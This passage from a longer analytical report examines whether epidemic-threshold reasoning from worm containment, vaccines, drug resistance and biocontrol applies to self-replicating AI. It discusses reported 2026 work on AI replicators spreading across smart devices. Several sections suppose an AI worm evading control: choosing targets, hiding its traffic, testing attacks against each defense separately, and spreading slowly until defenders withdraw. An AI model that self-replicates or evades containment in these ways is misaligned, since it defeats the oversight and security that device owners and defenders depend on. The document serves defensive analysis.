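Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the rate at which Code Red's probes arrived at one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and found a K of about 1.8 per hour. At that rate, the number of infected machines doubles every 23 minutes at first, and the worm spreads from 1 percent to 99 percent of the vulnerable machines in about five hours. The model assumes that the worm picks addresses at random, that all infected machines are equally fast, and that nobody patches or cleans any machines during the outbreak. Despite these crude assumptions, the curve followed the data reasonably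 well.

Because nobody cleans machines in this model, the worm always infects everything in the end. If defenders instead clean each machine after D hours, each one infects about K × D others at the start, and that number is R. To keep R below 1 in July 2001, defenders would have had to clean each machine within 33 minutes. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, patching had reduced K to about 0.7, which would have given them 86 minutes. They were much too slow to meet either limit. But patching had more than doubled the time available, and the owners who patched needed to know only which flaw to fix.

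Code Red is also evidence for the other side. An earlier version appeared on 13 July but never infected many machines. It had an error in its random number generator, so every copy tried the same sequences of addresses. The version that spread on 19 July was almost the same program with the error corrected. It exploited the same flaw in the same population of vulnerable machines. The main difference was how it chose its targets, so K is partly a property of the replicator.

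A separate worm, Code Red II, followed in August and mostly tried addresses close to the machine it was on. Staniford and colleagues thought this worked well because vulnerable machines tend to cluster. They also found the worm's spread much harder to model, since it depends on where the clusters are.

### How fast and how widely defenders must act

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) examined how effective any system for containing worms would have to be. They focused on containment because patching was too slow to affect an outbreak in progress. After Code Red, most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands of machines still had it six weeks later.

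They described containment systems by three variables. Reaction time is the time between a machine's infection and the moment every participant in the system acts on it. The containment method is either blacklisting, which refuses all traffic from addresses known to be infected, or content filtering, which refuses any traffic that contains the worm's signature. Deployment is how many networks take part, and which ones.

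Moore and colleagues simulated a worm resembling Code Red. It tried ten random addresses per second in a space of 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. Because a worm that happens to find vulnerable machines early can spread much faster than average, they ran each simulation at least 100 times and reported the infection level that 95 percent of the runs stayed under after 24 hours.

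When everyone took part, blacklisting held the worm to 1 percent of the vulnerable machines only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. The limit falls there because an infected machine makes 12,000 attempts in 20 minutes and about one address in 11,930 is vulnerable, so R, the average number of machines it infects, is almost exactly 1, the threshold for spread.

Content filtering gave defenders two hours. A blacklist has to name each infected machine, but one signature blocks every copy of the worm, including copies on machines that nobody has noticed yet. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm changes its code with every copy, a filter might need a new signature for each infected machine, which would make it no better than a blacklist. Disguise alone would then cut the defenders' time from two hours to 20 minutes. An AI worm that writes a different attack for each machine might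 have the same effect, even if it doesn't intend to hide.

Faster worms leave less time to react. To keep a worm that tries 100 addresses per second from infecting more than 10 percent of the vulnerable machines, a blacklist has to react within 3 minutes and a filter within 18. At 1,000 addresses per second, even a filter has to react within about 2 minutes.

Partial deployment weakened containment more than slow reaction did. With filters that reacted within two hours at the borders of three-quarters of all networks, the Code Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept the infected share below 5 percent, because most traffic passes through those providers. Against the worm that tried 100 addresses per second, filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not keep the infected share below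 18 percent, however fast they reacted.

A defense that blocks almost every attempt can still leave R well above 1 if the worm makes enough attempts. By a rough calculation, each infected machine would find about 700 vulnerable ones in a day if nothing blocked it. The 100 providers carry 98.9 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines, and the remaining 1.1 percent is enough for seven or eight new infections per infected machine per day.

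Moore and colleagues concluded that a system that prevented widespread infection would be very hard to build. Their results support the claim that the conditions for spread determine the outcome, but in 2003 those conditions favored the worms.

Moore and colleagues modeled a worm that chooses its targets well in the same way as a worm that makes more attempts per second, by giving it a higher contact rate. Someone who believes in thresholds can treat planning in the same way, as something that changes a number in the equation but not the equation itself. Moore and colleagues made an exception for worms that hide in ordinary traffic. The equations would still describe how those worms spread, but most practical ways of detecting and responding to them might fail, and then knowing the required reaction time would be of little use.

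### A limit on contacts

One defense from the same period doesn't depend on reaction time, because nobody has to notice the outbreak. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (2005), by Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi of Purdue University, proposed letting each machine contact at most M different addresses during a long period, such as a month. A machine that reaches the limit goes offline until someone has checked it thoroughly for infection. At the end of the period, someone checks every machine and the counts restart at zero.

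If a share p of all addresses belongs to vulnerable machines and the worm picks addresses at random, an infected machine that uses up its allowance infects on average

R = M × p

other machines. Sellke and colleagues treated the early outbreak as a branching process, a model in which each infected machine independently infects a random number of others. Such a process is certain to die out if the average is 1 or less, and otherwise it may go on growing. So the limit works if M is no more than 1/p.

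For Code Red, the chance p that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine is 360,000 divided by 2³², or about 0.000084, so 1/p is about 11,930. With a cap of 10,000 contacts, each infected machine infects about 0.84 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. An outbreak that starts from 10 machines reaches an average of about 60 in total. Sellke and colleagues calculated a 99 percent chance that it would stay below 360 machines, or 0.1 percent of the vulnerable population. With a cap of 5,000, they calculated a 95 percent chance that no more than 27 machines would ever have the worm.

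A worm's speed doesn't affect these results. Slammer, at about 4,000 addresses per second, would have used up its 10,000 contacts in less than three seconds, and Code Red, at about six per second, in 28 minutes. A worm that tried one address per minute would take a week. Given the same density of vulnerable machines, each copy of any of these worms would infect the same number of others. Existing proposals instead limited the rate of contacts, such as to one new address per second, which holds back fast worms but lets slow ones keep spreading. The cap on total contacts also needs no signature, so a worm can't evade the cap by changing its code.

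Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of traffic from 1,645 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to see whether the cap would disrupt normal work. In that time, 97 percent of the machines contacted fewer than 100 addresses. Only six contacted more than 1,000, and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so a cap of 5,000 would not have interrupted any of the machines.

This is about as close as the worm literature comes to a defense that doesn't depend on the replicator's plans, but it has weaknesses even against a worm that picks addresses at random. Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that it may need universal deployment to be most effective. If 1 percent of vulnerable machines had no cap and stayed infected for a month, each of them would infect about 1,300 others at Code Red's pace, and R for the whole population would be about 14. To keep R below 1, no more than about one machine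 in 8,000 could go without the cap.

The other weak point is that the scheme, though it needs no early warning, relies on the monthly check to find the worm. A copy that survived the check would start the next month with a fresh allowance and infect another 0.84 machines, for a total of about 1.7. Waiting therefore helps a worm under this scheme only if it can also hide from the check.

### When the worm chooses its targets

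The figure of 0.84 also assumes that the worm has no information about which machines are vulnerable, so nearly all of its 10,000 attempts go to addresses with no vulnerable machine. A worm that plans might find in its host's records which machines exist and what software they run. If it used such information to choose targets so that one in 100 was vulnerable, each infected machine could infect about 100 others under the same cap.

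| Share of contacted addresses that are vulnerable | New infections per machine with a cap of 10,000 | Cap that brings R down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11,930 (random choice) | 0.84 | 11,930 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

The threshold still applies when a worm targets machines more accurately. A cap of 100 addresses would stop a worm that finds one vulnerable machine in 100 attempts, just as a cap of 11,930 stops one that picks addresses at random. Even a cap of 100 would have left 97 percent of the Berkeley machines unaffected, though a modern computer can contact that many addresses in a morning of ordinary browsing. But a defender who had measured p during a random outbreak and set the cap at 10,000 would have set it 100 times too high for the better-targeted worm. As targeting improves, the cap needed to stop a worm falls toward a level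 that would make the machine useless to its owner. Sellke and colleagues left the study of worms that prefer certain targets to future work.

Planning doesn't change the threshold, but it does change the numbers that determine R. Better targeting raises the share of contacts that succeed, hiding keeps machines infected longer, and trying several routes raises the chance of getting into each machine. A defender who wants to rely on the threshold has to calculate R from the values a planner could achieve, which may be much worse than any measured in past outbreaks.

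Choosing targets well does not increase the number of vulnerable machines, so an R of 100 cannot last. Ten infected machines would infect 1,000, those would infect 100,000, and the next generation would run out of vulnerable machines. Each machine that its owner fixes reduces the largest possible outbreak, even if the worm can recognize fixed machines and wastes no time on them. An AI system that finds new flaws could get around this limit by increasing the number of vulnerable machines, so that number matters more than it did for Code Red.

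### Old measures against an AI replicator

The slow replicator that Anthropic described in October 2026 would run on cheap connected devices such as streaming boxes. Two of the company's researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), put its doubling time at days in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic also said that such a network could keep growing if its devices infected enough additional machines. This is the threshold condition, and it means that slowness alone doesn't stop a replicator, though it does give defenders more time to find each infected device.

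Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects AI models that copy themselves to appear, but he thinks the right response is mostly what security engineers have recommended for decades. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), he recommends hardened devices, patching, isolation and good passwords, and predicts that misbehaving agents will "have a hard time" against hardened devices. He thinks AI changes the economics of attack but won't do anything fundamentally new. The people who spread Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras, had to do some work for each new type of device, and an AI system might do that work instead.

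Bailey's advice fits the threshold argument well, since an owner can follow all of it without any theory about the attacker. Following it also makes good targeting less valuable, because a list of every machine on a network is not much help if the worm can get into only a few of them.

How well it would work against a capable model is uncertain. Anthropic left the devices in its replication test without passwords, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that the company did not test real-world security controls, so the experiment is not evidence for or against Bailey's prediction. The July break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence against that prediction, but the agents there ran on far stronger models than a streaming box could hold.

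Bailey also objects to calling Anthropic's design a worm. The design splits a model across several devices, and he expects a real version to install a small coordination tool on most machines, which would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, defenders could disrupt communication between the machines as well as attack individual devices, because a machine cut off from the rest could do little.

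Ciaran Martin doubts that the danger is as large as Anthropic suggests. He told the Cyprus Mail that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". This is a fair judgment of the experiment, since no small model completed the whole process of replication by itself. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver found the same results worrying, because a worm that improvises and depends on no central service might have no single place where anyone could shut it down. Both may be correct, since Martin is talking about what the models could do in October 2026 and Li about what would follow if they could do more.

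Anthropic proposed measures that Engadget calls "surprisingly old school". Internet providers would notify customers whose devices are infected and then restrict them to a short list of safe websites. Governments would follow the United Kingdom in banning easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* adds that providers could look for unusual traffic, such as downloads of several gigabytes to a streaming box. 24tv.ua's *На этот раз дело серьезно* also lists decoy devices that would capture what a worm installs. Only the search for large downloads has much to do with AI, and it works because a model is much bigger than an ordinary worm.

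Some evidence supports restricting customers. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that this kind of quarantine cleared 92 percent of Mirai infections in 14 days, compared with 74 percent where nobody notified the customer. If infections are cleared at a steady rate, they last about 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without it. R is proportional to how long an infection lasts, so quarantine would cut R by nearly half. That would stop a replicator with an R of up to about 1.9 but only slow one with an R of 3.

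Cleaning at the higher rate would remove copies faster than a replicator could make them if its doubling time without interference were more than about 3.8 days. At the lower rate, the doubling time would have to be more than 7.2 days. Anthropic's estimate of a "doubling time of days" could fall on either side of both thresholds. The calculation assumes that providers could recognize an AI replicator as easily as they recognized Mirai.

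Hiding from the providers would slow a worm's spread. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic sees a tradeoff between stealth and speed that favors defenders. A worm could avoid attention by sending its model slowly, in small pieces. But if this halves the number of devices it infects per week, each infection has to last more than twice as long for R to rise. A worm that plans could find the best compromise, but its R would still be lower than if nobody were looking.

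### Well known and poorly applied

The usual reply is that everyone knows these measures but too few people carry them out. Bailey largely agrees. He thinks the main lesson of Anthropic's research is that people keep forgetting what they have learned about security, and Engadget calls his remedies easy to describe and notoriously difficult to implement. Kumari's *TVs, appliances could become launchpads for AI-driven attacks* reports that Jaydeep Singh, a manager at the security company Kaspersky, said attackers would probably use default passwords, exposed services and outdated software, and called on people to fix the basics now. Kaspersky sells security products, but the record of cheap devices supports him. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million of them, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes.

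Some devices are compromised before anyone buys them. ChannelNews' *Google-Certified Android TV Boxes Hit By Malware As AI Worm Threat Emerges* reports that Google dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google says the manufacturer deliberately installed a backdoor in them, and some carried Google's security certificate. A strong password does not protect against a backdoor built in by the manufacturer. Google disrupted the botnet by taking down the servers that controlled it, but the malware is still on the boxes. Taking down servers would not work against a replicator that doesn't rely on central ones.

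This reply is compatible with the threshold argument. If botnets of a million devices or more are common, then conditions on cheap devices favor the attackers, and the argument implies that a capable AI replicator would spread there too. But the reply weakens the reassurance that people draw from the argument, which depends on defenders actually holding R below 1, not just being able to.

Partial measures are still worth taking, and a small change to the logistic model shows how much. Suppose that owners clean infected machines at a steady rate but leave them vulnerable, so that the worm can return. The infected share then settles where new infections balance cleaning, at

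a = 1 − 1/R

where R is the value at the start of the outbreak. With an R of 5, the worm ends up on 80 percent of the vulnerable machines at any time. With an R of 2 it holds half of them, and with an R of 1.1 about 9 percent. Defenders who reduce R from 5 to 1.1 have not ended the outbreak, but they have made it nearly nine times smaller.

Anthropic seems to expect such an outcome. Scripps News reports that the company concluded society should harden its systems while preparing for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay". Code Red came close to persisting indefinitely without any planning. It stopped spreading on a fixed date each month, started again the next month from machines with wrong clocks, and was still returning when Staniford and colleagues wrote about it in 2002.

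Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, told Scripps News that people could stop a runaway AI by turning off the power. That works for any one machine, but the households that could switch off two million streaming boxes mostly don't know that anything is wrong. Schneier also wants AI companies to be liable for the damage their products do, as other manufacturers are, whereas Anthropic's proposals put the work on device makers and internet providers.

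Incentives explain much of the neglect. The owner of an infected streaming box loses little, because it still plays films. The company that made it cheaply has already been paid. An internet provider that quarantines a customer has to handle the complaint, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Britain's ban on default passwords changes what manufacturers may sell, but it does not fix the boxes that people already own. Schneier notes that owners often cannot patch such devices at all, and says that the way to fix a home router with a known flaw is to throw it away and buy a new one.

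## The case that defenses already face adaptation: vaccines, drugs and biocontrol

Doctors have long faced pathogens that change in response to treatment. Within six years of penicillin's introduction, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it. Resistance spread without foresight, because a few bacteria happened to survive the drug and their descendants became the majority.

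People who hold the third view of AI replicators argue from cases like this one. They say selection gets around defenses without foresight, so medicine and pest control have already had to defend against things that adapt. If some of those defenses lasted anyway, people who make the planning argument are wrong to dismiss them as victories over opponents that couldn't respond.

How much this proves depends on why those defenses lasted. If a vaccine lasted because the pathogen had no way to evade it, that is encouraging. But if a way existed and natural selection was poor at finding it, an AI that plans might still find it.

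### Why drugs fail and vaccines last

Pathogens evolved resistance to most drugs soon after the drugs were introduced, but most human vaccines still work after decades. This difference is surprising because drugs and vaccines both kill the pathogens that can't resist them, which should strongly favor any variant that can. Kennedy and Read (2017) set out to explain it in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*

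The kind of pathogen doesn't explain this difference between drugs and vaccines. Doctors mostly use drugs against bacteria and vaccines against viruses, but influenza and herpes viruses became resistant to antiviral drugs within a few years of the drugs' approval. The measles virus mutates about as fast as other viruses of its type, and in the laboratory it readily escapes a single antibody, an immune protein that binds to one site on a pathogen. Measles is therefore a better test of whether vaccines withstand adaptation than smallpox, whose virus copies its DNA unusually accurately.

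Timing is one of the two parts of Kennedy and Read's explanation. An infection usually begins with a few virus particles or bacteria, which multiply to enormous numbers before the patient feels ill. A drug prescribed at that point acts on a large, varied population that may already include resistant members. Immunity from a vaccine acts while the population is still small. In experiments on monkeys, measles vaccination reduced the amount of virus at least a thousandfold, which left far fewer copies in which a useful mutation could occur.

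Timing also affects whether slight resistance gives a variant an advantage. In a patient who starts treatment late, a slightly resistant variant stays infectious longer than other variants, so it reaches more new hosts. In a vaccinated person, the resistant variant and the others may never become numerous enough to spread.

The effect of the HIV drug zidovudine depends on when it is taken. HIV patients who took it without other HIV drugs routinely developed resistant virus, while health workers who took it just after exposure had about a fifth of the usual risk of infection. But early use can backfire if resistant variants are already circulating, because it helps them displace susceptible ones.

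The other reason is that vaccines have more targets than drugs. A drug often interferes with one step in one chemical pathway, while a vaccine typically exposes the immune system to several proteins, each with several sites where antibodies can bind. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin, and the set differs from person to person. A variant that escapes some of one person's antibodies therefore has little advantage in anyone else.

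### The arithmetic of several targets

Suppose that a new copy of a pathogen has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying a mutation that escapes a given target. If escapes from different targets are independent, the chances multiply:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

So one copy in 10¹⁸ escapes three targets. The number of copies in an infection determines how much this matters. Suppose there are a billion copies in an infection treated late and a million in one that immunity has limited.

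| Independent targets | Chance that a copy escapes all of them | Expected escapes among a billion copies | Expected escapes among a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |

A single drug given late will almost certainly meet resistance. If a treatment has three targets, a billion infections of the larger size would produce only about one case in which the pathogen escapes all three.

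The defenses have to act at the same time. If a doctor gives three drugs one after another, about 1,000 copies survive the first drug and grow back to a billion. About 1,000 of those survive the second drug, and so on, until the pathogen is resistant to all three. When the patient takes the drugs together, the other two drugs kill a copy that resists only one, so it leaves no descendants that could mutate again. Doctors treat HIV and tuberculosis with drug combinations for this reason, and this largely prevents resistance in patients who take every dose.

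The escapes must also be independent. If a single mutation with a probability of about 10⁻⁹ defeated all three defenses, a full escape would be a billion times more likely than the table shows, and adding a fourth target of the same kind would not help.

Kennedy and Read describe how vaccinated farmed salmon and trout began to fall ill from a new form of the bacterium *Yersinia ruckeri* that had lost its flagella, the whip-like threads it swims with. The form had arisen separately in four lineages, each time through a single mutation affecting the same pathway, and that mutation was enough to escape many of the immune system's attacks. The immunity that the hepatitis B vaccine gives depends almost entirely on a single site of nine amino acids, and several different single mutations let the virus escape. The vaccine has still greatly reduced the disease.

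### Influenza and SARS-CoV-2

Influenza is the best-known exception to the durability of vaccines. Manufacturers have to update the vaccine regularly because the virus keeps changing the parts that antibodies recognize. Kennedy and Read point out that it would do this without any vaccine, since immunity in people who have recovered from one strain already favors strains that can escape it. They also discuss the biologist Angela McLean's argument that vaccines against measles, polio and smallpox last because they imitate natural immunity those viruses had failed to evade for thousands of years. On that argument, influenza vaccines don't last because they imitate immunity the virus was already evading.

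In November 2020, before the first mass vaccinations against COVID-19, *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* (Kennedy and Read, 2020) proposed using samples from the vaccine trials to estimate the risk of resistance. The Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2, which appeared in late 2021, infected many vaccinated people, although the original vaccines still prevented much severe illness. Manufacturers updated their vaccines in 2022.

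This fits the 2017 account only loosely. The vaccines did not reliably stop infection and transmission, so they had only part of the benefit of acting early. But most of those used in Europe and North America presented the virus's whole spike protein, which has many sites where antibodies can bind, and Omicron had changed many of those sites. Selection can evidently accumulate many changes if partly changed viruses survive along the way. When each target is only a weak obstacle, having several gives much less protection than the multiplication suggests.

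### Marek's disease

Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens, shows how a virus can evolve when vaccines prevent illness but not spread. Epidemiologists call such vaccines leaky. The virus has undermined two generations of them, and Kennedy and Read consider Marek's disease the best-documented case of vaccine resistance.

A strain that kills its host quickly normally limits its own spread, because dead hosts soon stop infecting others. *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) showed experimentally that immunity can remove this limit. Chickens that had been vaccinated, or whose mothers had been, lived longer after infection, which gave extremely lethal strains time to spread to other birds.

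The vaccine increased one term in the formula for R, the duration of infectiousness. If a leaky vaccine halved the chance of transmission per contact but kept infected birds alive three times as long, R for the most lethal strain would rise by half, since 0.5 × 3 is 1.5. A vaccine that stops transmission does not have this effect. *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions*, a commentary on the experiments, describes a host given a transmission-blocking vaccine as an evolutionary dead end for the pathogen.

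It is less certain whether vaccination caused the virus's actual rise in virulence. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* suggests another cause, the move to large, crowded flocks in the early 1960s. Marek's disease became much deadlier then, before there was a vaccine. *Livestock disease resilience*, a review, finds the vaccine explanation plausible but not yet directly supported by transmission studies. It also cites an experiment in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if they caught the virus from vaccinated birds than from unvaccinated ones. *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* (Bull and Antia, 2022) questions how far the theory extends beyond Marek's disease, because it assumes a particular trade-off between spreading and killing the host. The experiments by Read and colleagues therefore show that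 leaky vaccination can let highly virulent strains spread, but not how often this happens.

### Biocontrol agents evolve too, or fail to

In biological control, the defense may evolve as well as the pest. In 1950 Australia released a strain of myxoma virus to control European rabbits, and it killed an estimated 99.8 percent of those it infected. Within two years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly milder strains had taken over, even though people kept releasing lethal virus. These strains still killed 90 to 99 percent of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus from the rabbits' sores to new hosts.

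*Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* puts the fatality rate of the variants that came to dominate at 60 to 95 percent. Meanwhile, the rabbits were evolving resistance. In laboratory rabbits, virus samples from the 1990s caused a new and highly lethal collapse of the immune system, and some killed faster than the original strain. The researchers interpreted this as the virus's adaptation to resistant wild rabbits. But *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* found that resistance rose in steps that depended partly on food supply, rabbit numbers and the insects that carried the virus, so the contest was not a simple arms race.

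Australia released a virus to kill rabbits, but selection favored strains that spread well between them. Anyone who releases a control agent that reproduces, including a worm meant to remove other worms, risks selection favoring its spread over its intended purpose.

New Zealand's biological control of the Argentine stem weevil seems to have weakened because the control agent, a wasp, changed too little. The weevil damages ryegrass pastures, costing up to NZ$200 million a year. In the 1990s scientists released the wasp, a South American species that lays an egg inside the adult weevil, which soon becomes sterile and later dies. This worked at first, but *Apparent Acquired Resistance by a Weevil to Its Parasitoid* reports that the share of weevils carrying wasp larvae has since declined notably and that pasture damage has reappeared.

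Biocontrol agents usually keep working once they are established, partly because they can evolve in response to the pest, as *Genetic Diversity in Invasive Populations of Argentine Stem Weevil* notes. But the wasp used against this weevil reproduces without mating, so its offspring vary little. *Asymmetry in reproduction strategies drives evolution of resistance in biological control systems* models a weevil population with inherited variation and a wasp population with none, and attributes the weevil's resistance to this imbalance. The explanation is reasonable, but nobody has measured the inherited variation it depends on, so the model takes its evolutionary values from an older model.

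### Choosy females and sterile males

The release of sterile males has a better record. Wild females can't evolve resistance to the sterility itself, because radiation causes an almost unlimited variety of lethal mutations in the sperm, so they can only evolve to avoid the males. *Conceptual framework and rationale*, a paper on using the technique against mosquitoes, gives three conditions for this: mating with a sterile male must leave a female with fewer offspring, sterile males must differ recognizably from fertile ones, and females must inherit the ability to tell the difference. The first condition is always met, because the female loses her whole brood.

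Melon flies in Japan evolved to avoid mating with sterile males. A programme to eradicate the fly from the islands of Okinawa Prefecture began in 1972. *Release of genetically engineered insects* reports that wild females came to reject the sterile males during the releases. The managers changed the number of males they released and still eradicated the fly. *Eradication of the Melon Fly, Bactrocera cucurbitae Coquillett, by Mass Release* dates its disappearance from the Okinawa group of islands to 1990 and from the last group to 1993.

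Bull and Gomulkiewicz (2022), in *The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination*, explain with a mathematical model why such resistance usually comes too late. Let M be the number of fertile males, S the number of sterile males, and π the strength of a female's preference for fertile ones, where 1 means no preference. Her chance of a fertile mating is

P = πM / (πM + S)

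If a fertile mating produces b daughters that survive to breed, the population shrinks when b × P is below 1, the same condition as R below 1.

In one example, there are 3 million sterile males and 330,000 fertile ones, and b is 10. An ordinary female has a P of about 0.099 and leaves 0.99 daughters on average, so the population starts to shrink. A choosy female with a π of 4 leaves about three daughters, so choosy females become more numerous. But nearly all the fertile males are sons of ordinary females, so the number of fertile males falls. By the formula, once fewer than about 83,000 fertile males remain, choosy females also leave fewer than one daughter each.

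Evolution can save a fly population only if choosy females become common enough before the population collapses. In a simulation that began with 0.9 percent choosy females, the flies died out while the choosy share was still rising. With 3 percent at the start, the population recovered, but a 5 percent larger release would have eliminated it too.

The result depends on managers keeping releases constant as the pest declines. If they reduce releases in proportion to the number of wild males, P stays the same for choosy females, who still leave three daughters each. Stopping and restarting the programme also gives choosiness time to spread.

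### The screwworm's return

The United States declared the screwworm fly eradicated in 1966. The entomologist David Taylor told FactCheck.org that large outbreaks continued through the 1970s and that the country was free of the fly only from about 1980 (*Democrats’ and Republicans’ Screwworm Blame Spin*, 2026). The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* reports 95,000 US cases in 1972 alone. Part of the problem was evolution in the factory that bred sterile flies for release. Flies bred there for many generations adapt to the factory, and the males may become worse at mating in the wild. Bull and Gomulkiewicz report that the programme weakened for this reason in the 1970s and recovered when managers replaced the stock with wild flies.

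The programme later pushed the screwworm south through Mexico and Central America. From 2006, Panama was free of it except in Darién, the province next to Colombia. Planes dropped tens of millions of sterile flies there each week to keep the screwworm from spreading back north.

That barrier failed around 2022. Panama's recorded cases rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500 in 2023, according to *New World Screwworm Outbreak in Central America and Mexico*, a page by APHIS, the animal health agency of the US Department of Agriculture. The fly reached Costa Rica by mid-2023, Nicaragua by March 2024 and Mexico by November 2024. On 3 June 2026 the department announced that a calf in Texas was infested.

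The response seemed to be working over the summer. Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) reports only four new US infestations in August and three in September. The entomologist Sonja Swiger thought heat and drought had suppressed the flies. When the weather cooled, cases rose to 36 in October and 104 in November. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports a total of 191 infestations from June to 29 November across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, with 97 still active.

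There are too few sterile flies to cover this territory. Factories in Panama and Mexico together make about 200 million a week. The department moved some releases from Texas to Arizona and New Mexico, and more cases followed in South Texas. A new Texas factory is due to open in April 2027 and, according to the Daily Beast, will be able to supply 300 million a week, but production will take time to build up.

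People disagree about why the barrier failed. Taylor and Paul Kaiser, a retired insect geneticist who helped run two sterile-fly factories, blame the factory strain, though Taylor cautions that this is only a suspicion. The strain had been in use for 16 years by 2022, and entomologists recommend a new one at least every eight years. The factory tested basic functions but had no direct way to test whether the males could still compete in the wild.

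The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Screwworm Fight Will Fail Unless Governments Shut Down Illegal Cattle Trafficking* (2026) instead calls illegal and unregulated cattle movement the root cause. Kaiser replies that smugglers had brought infested cattle into Darién every year without starting an outbreak. He and Taylor accept that smuggling made matters worse once the barrier had failed. In Salon's *We once rid the US of this nasty parasite* (2025), an APHIS official cited both cattle movements and new farms in the barrier region. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization also cites gaps in surveillance.

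Whatever started the outbreak, there were too few sterile flies to stop it. Until recently, only the factory in Panama could make them, at most 100 million a week. Another factory in Mexico had closed in 2012, when governments believed they no longer needed it. Taylor thinks this shortage meant the screwworm was bound to reach the United States once it was in Nicaragua.

If Taylor and Kaiser are right, the sterile flies evolved, as they had in the 1970s, and nobody replaced them in time, so the wild screwworm didn't need to evolve resistance. The case is therefore strong evidence that a working defense can decay unnoticed, but only weak evidence about opponents that adapt.

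### What selection cannot do

Selection works through accidental variants and deaths over generations, and defenders can interfere with that process. They can keep the population small so that useful variants are rare, or make it collapse before those variants spread. An AI that plans can adapt without accidental variants or the loss of copies. Keeping the number of copies low would still leave it with less computing power and fewer places to experiment, but a single copy might already have several alternative plans ready.

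Selection also can't favor a change that is harmful now because it will be useful later. If a virus escapes one of three strong defenses, the other two still kill it, and its progress is lost. Pathogens can partly get around this by acquiring genes that evolved elsewhere. One type of pneumococcus, a cause of pneumonia, escaped a vaccine by exchanging genes with a type the vaccine didn't target, which gave it the change it needed in one step. An AI that plans can do something similar deliberately, by working out a response to each defense separately, keeping them all, and using them together.

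Several defenses are much harder to defeat together if a planner can't test its ideas against each one separately. Suppose a planner could only try ideas at random, and each try had a one-in-a-million chance of defeating any given defense. If it could test against one defense at a time, it would need about 3 million tries to defeat three of them. If it could test only against all three together, and learned only whether the whole attempt had succeeded, it would need about 10¹⁸. At a thousand tries per second, the first search would take about 50 minutes and the second about 32 million years.

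Having many targets should therefore protect against a planning AI only if the AI can't practice on each target separately. Antivirus software that anyone can buy fails this condition, because an attacker can run it privately as often as it likes. An alarm inside a company's network may meet it, since an intruder might have no copy of the alarm and get no sign that it had set the alarm off. The defenses also need to be independent, as they do against bacteria. Three security products count as one target if the same administrator password can switch them all off.

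The advantage of variety among hosts carries over less well to AI that plans. Kennedy and Read explain that resistance to one drug helps a pathogen only in patients who take that drug, and may be a disadvantage in others, so using different drugs in different patients slows the spread of resistance. An AI that plans can avoid this disadvantage by using each method only where it helps. The prototype worm built by Guan and colleagues devised a separate attack for each machine. Such a worm would still need time and computation for each new kind of machine, but success on one machine need not make it worse at attacking the next.

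Pathogens can fail an enormous number of times because nobody outside the body notices when an antibody disables a virus particle. A worm that plans is at a disadvantage here, since its failed attempts can give it away. It may get far fewer tries than a virus does, which favors defenses that make failures visible.

Blocking transmission should matter just as much against AI that plans. Software that stops an intruder from damaging files but leaves it in place resembles the vaccine for Marek's disease, because the machine keeps working and its owner has less reason to look for an infection. Removing something the replicator can't replace, as defenders do when they disconnect a machine, should also matter just as much.

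Keeping up the effort as cases fall is also valuable against AI that plans. Mexico's sterile-fly factory closed because the screwworm seemed to be under control. The screwworm did not plan that closure, but an AI might deliberately cause a similar one by spreading slowly and keeping visible infections rare until defenders moved their money elsewhere.

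## Worms directed by people

The Conficker worm is the closest past case of a replicator with a planner behind it, because its author took account of what defenders were about to do, which selection cannot. The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm. The study refers to a single author for convenience, although nobody outside knew whether one person or several had written the worm.

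### Conficker, move by move

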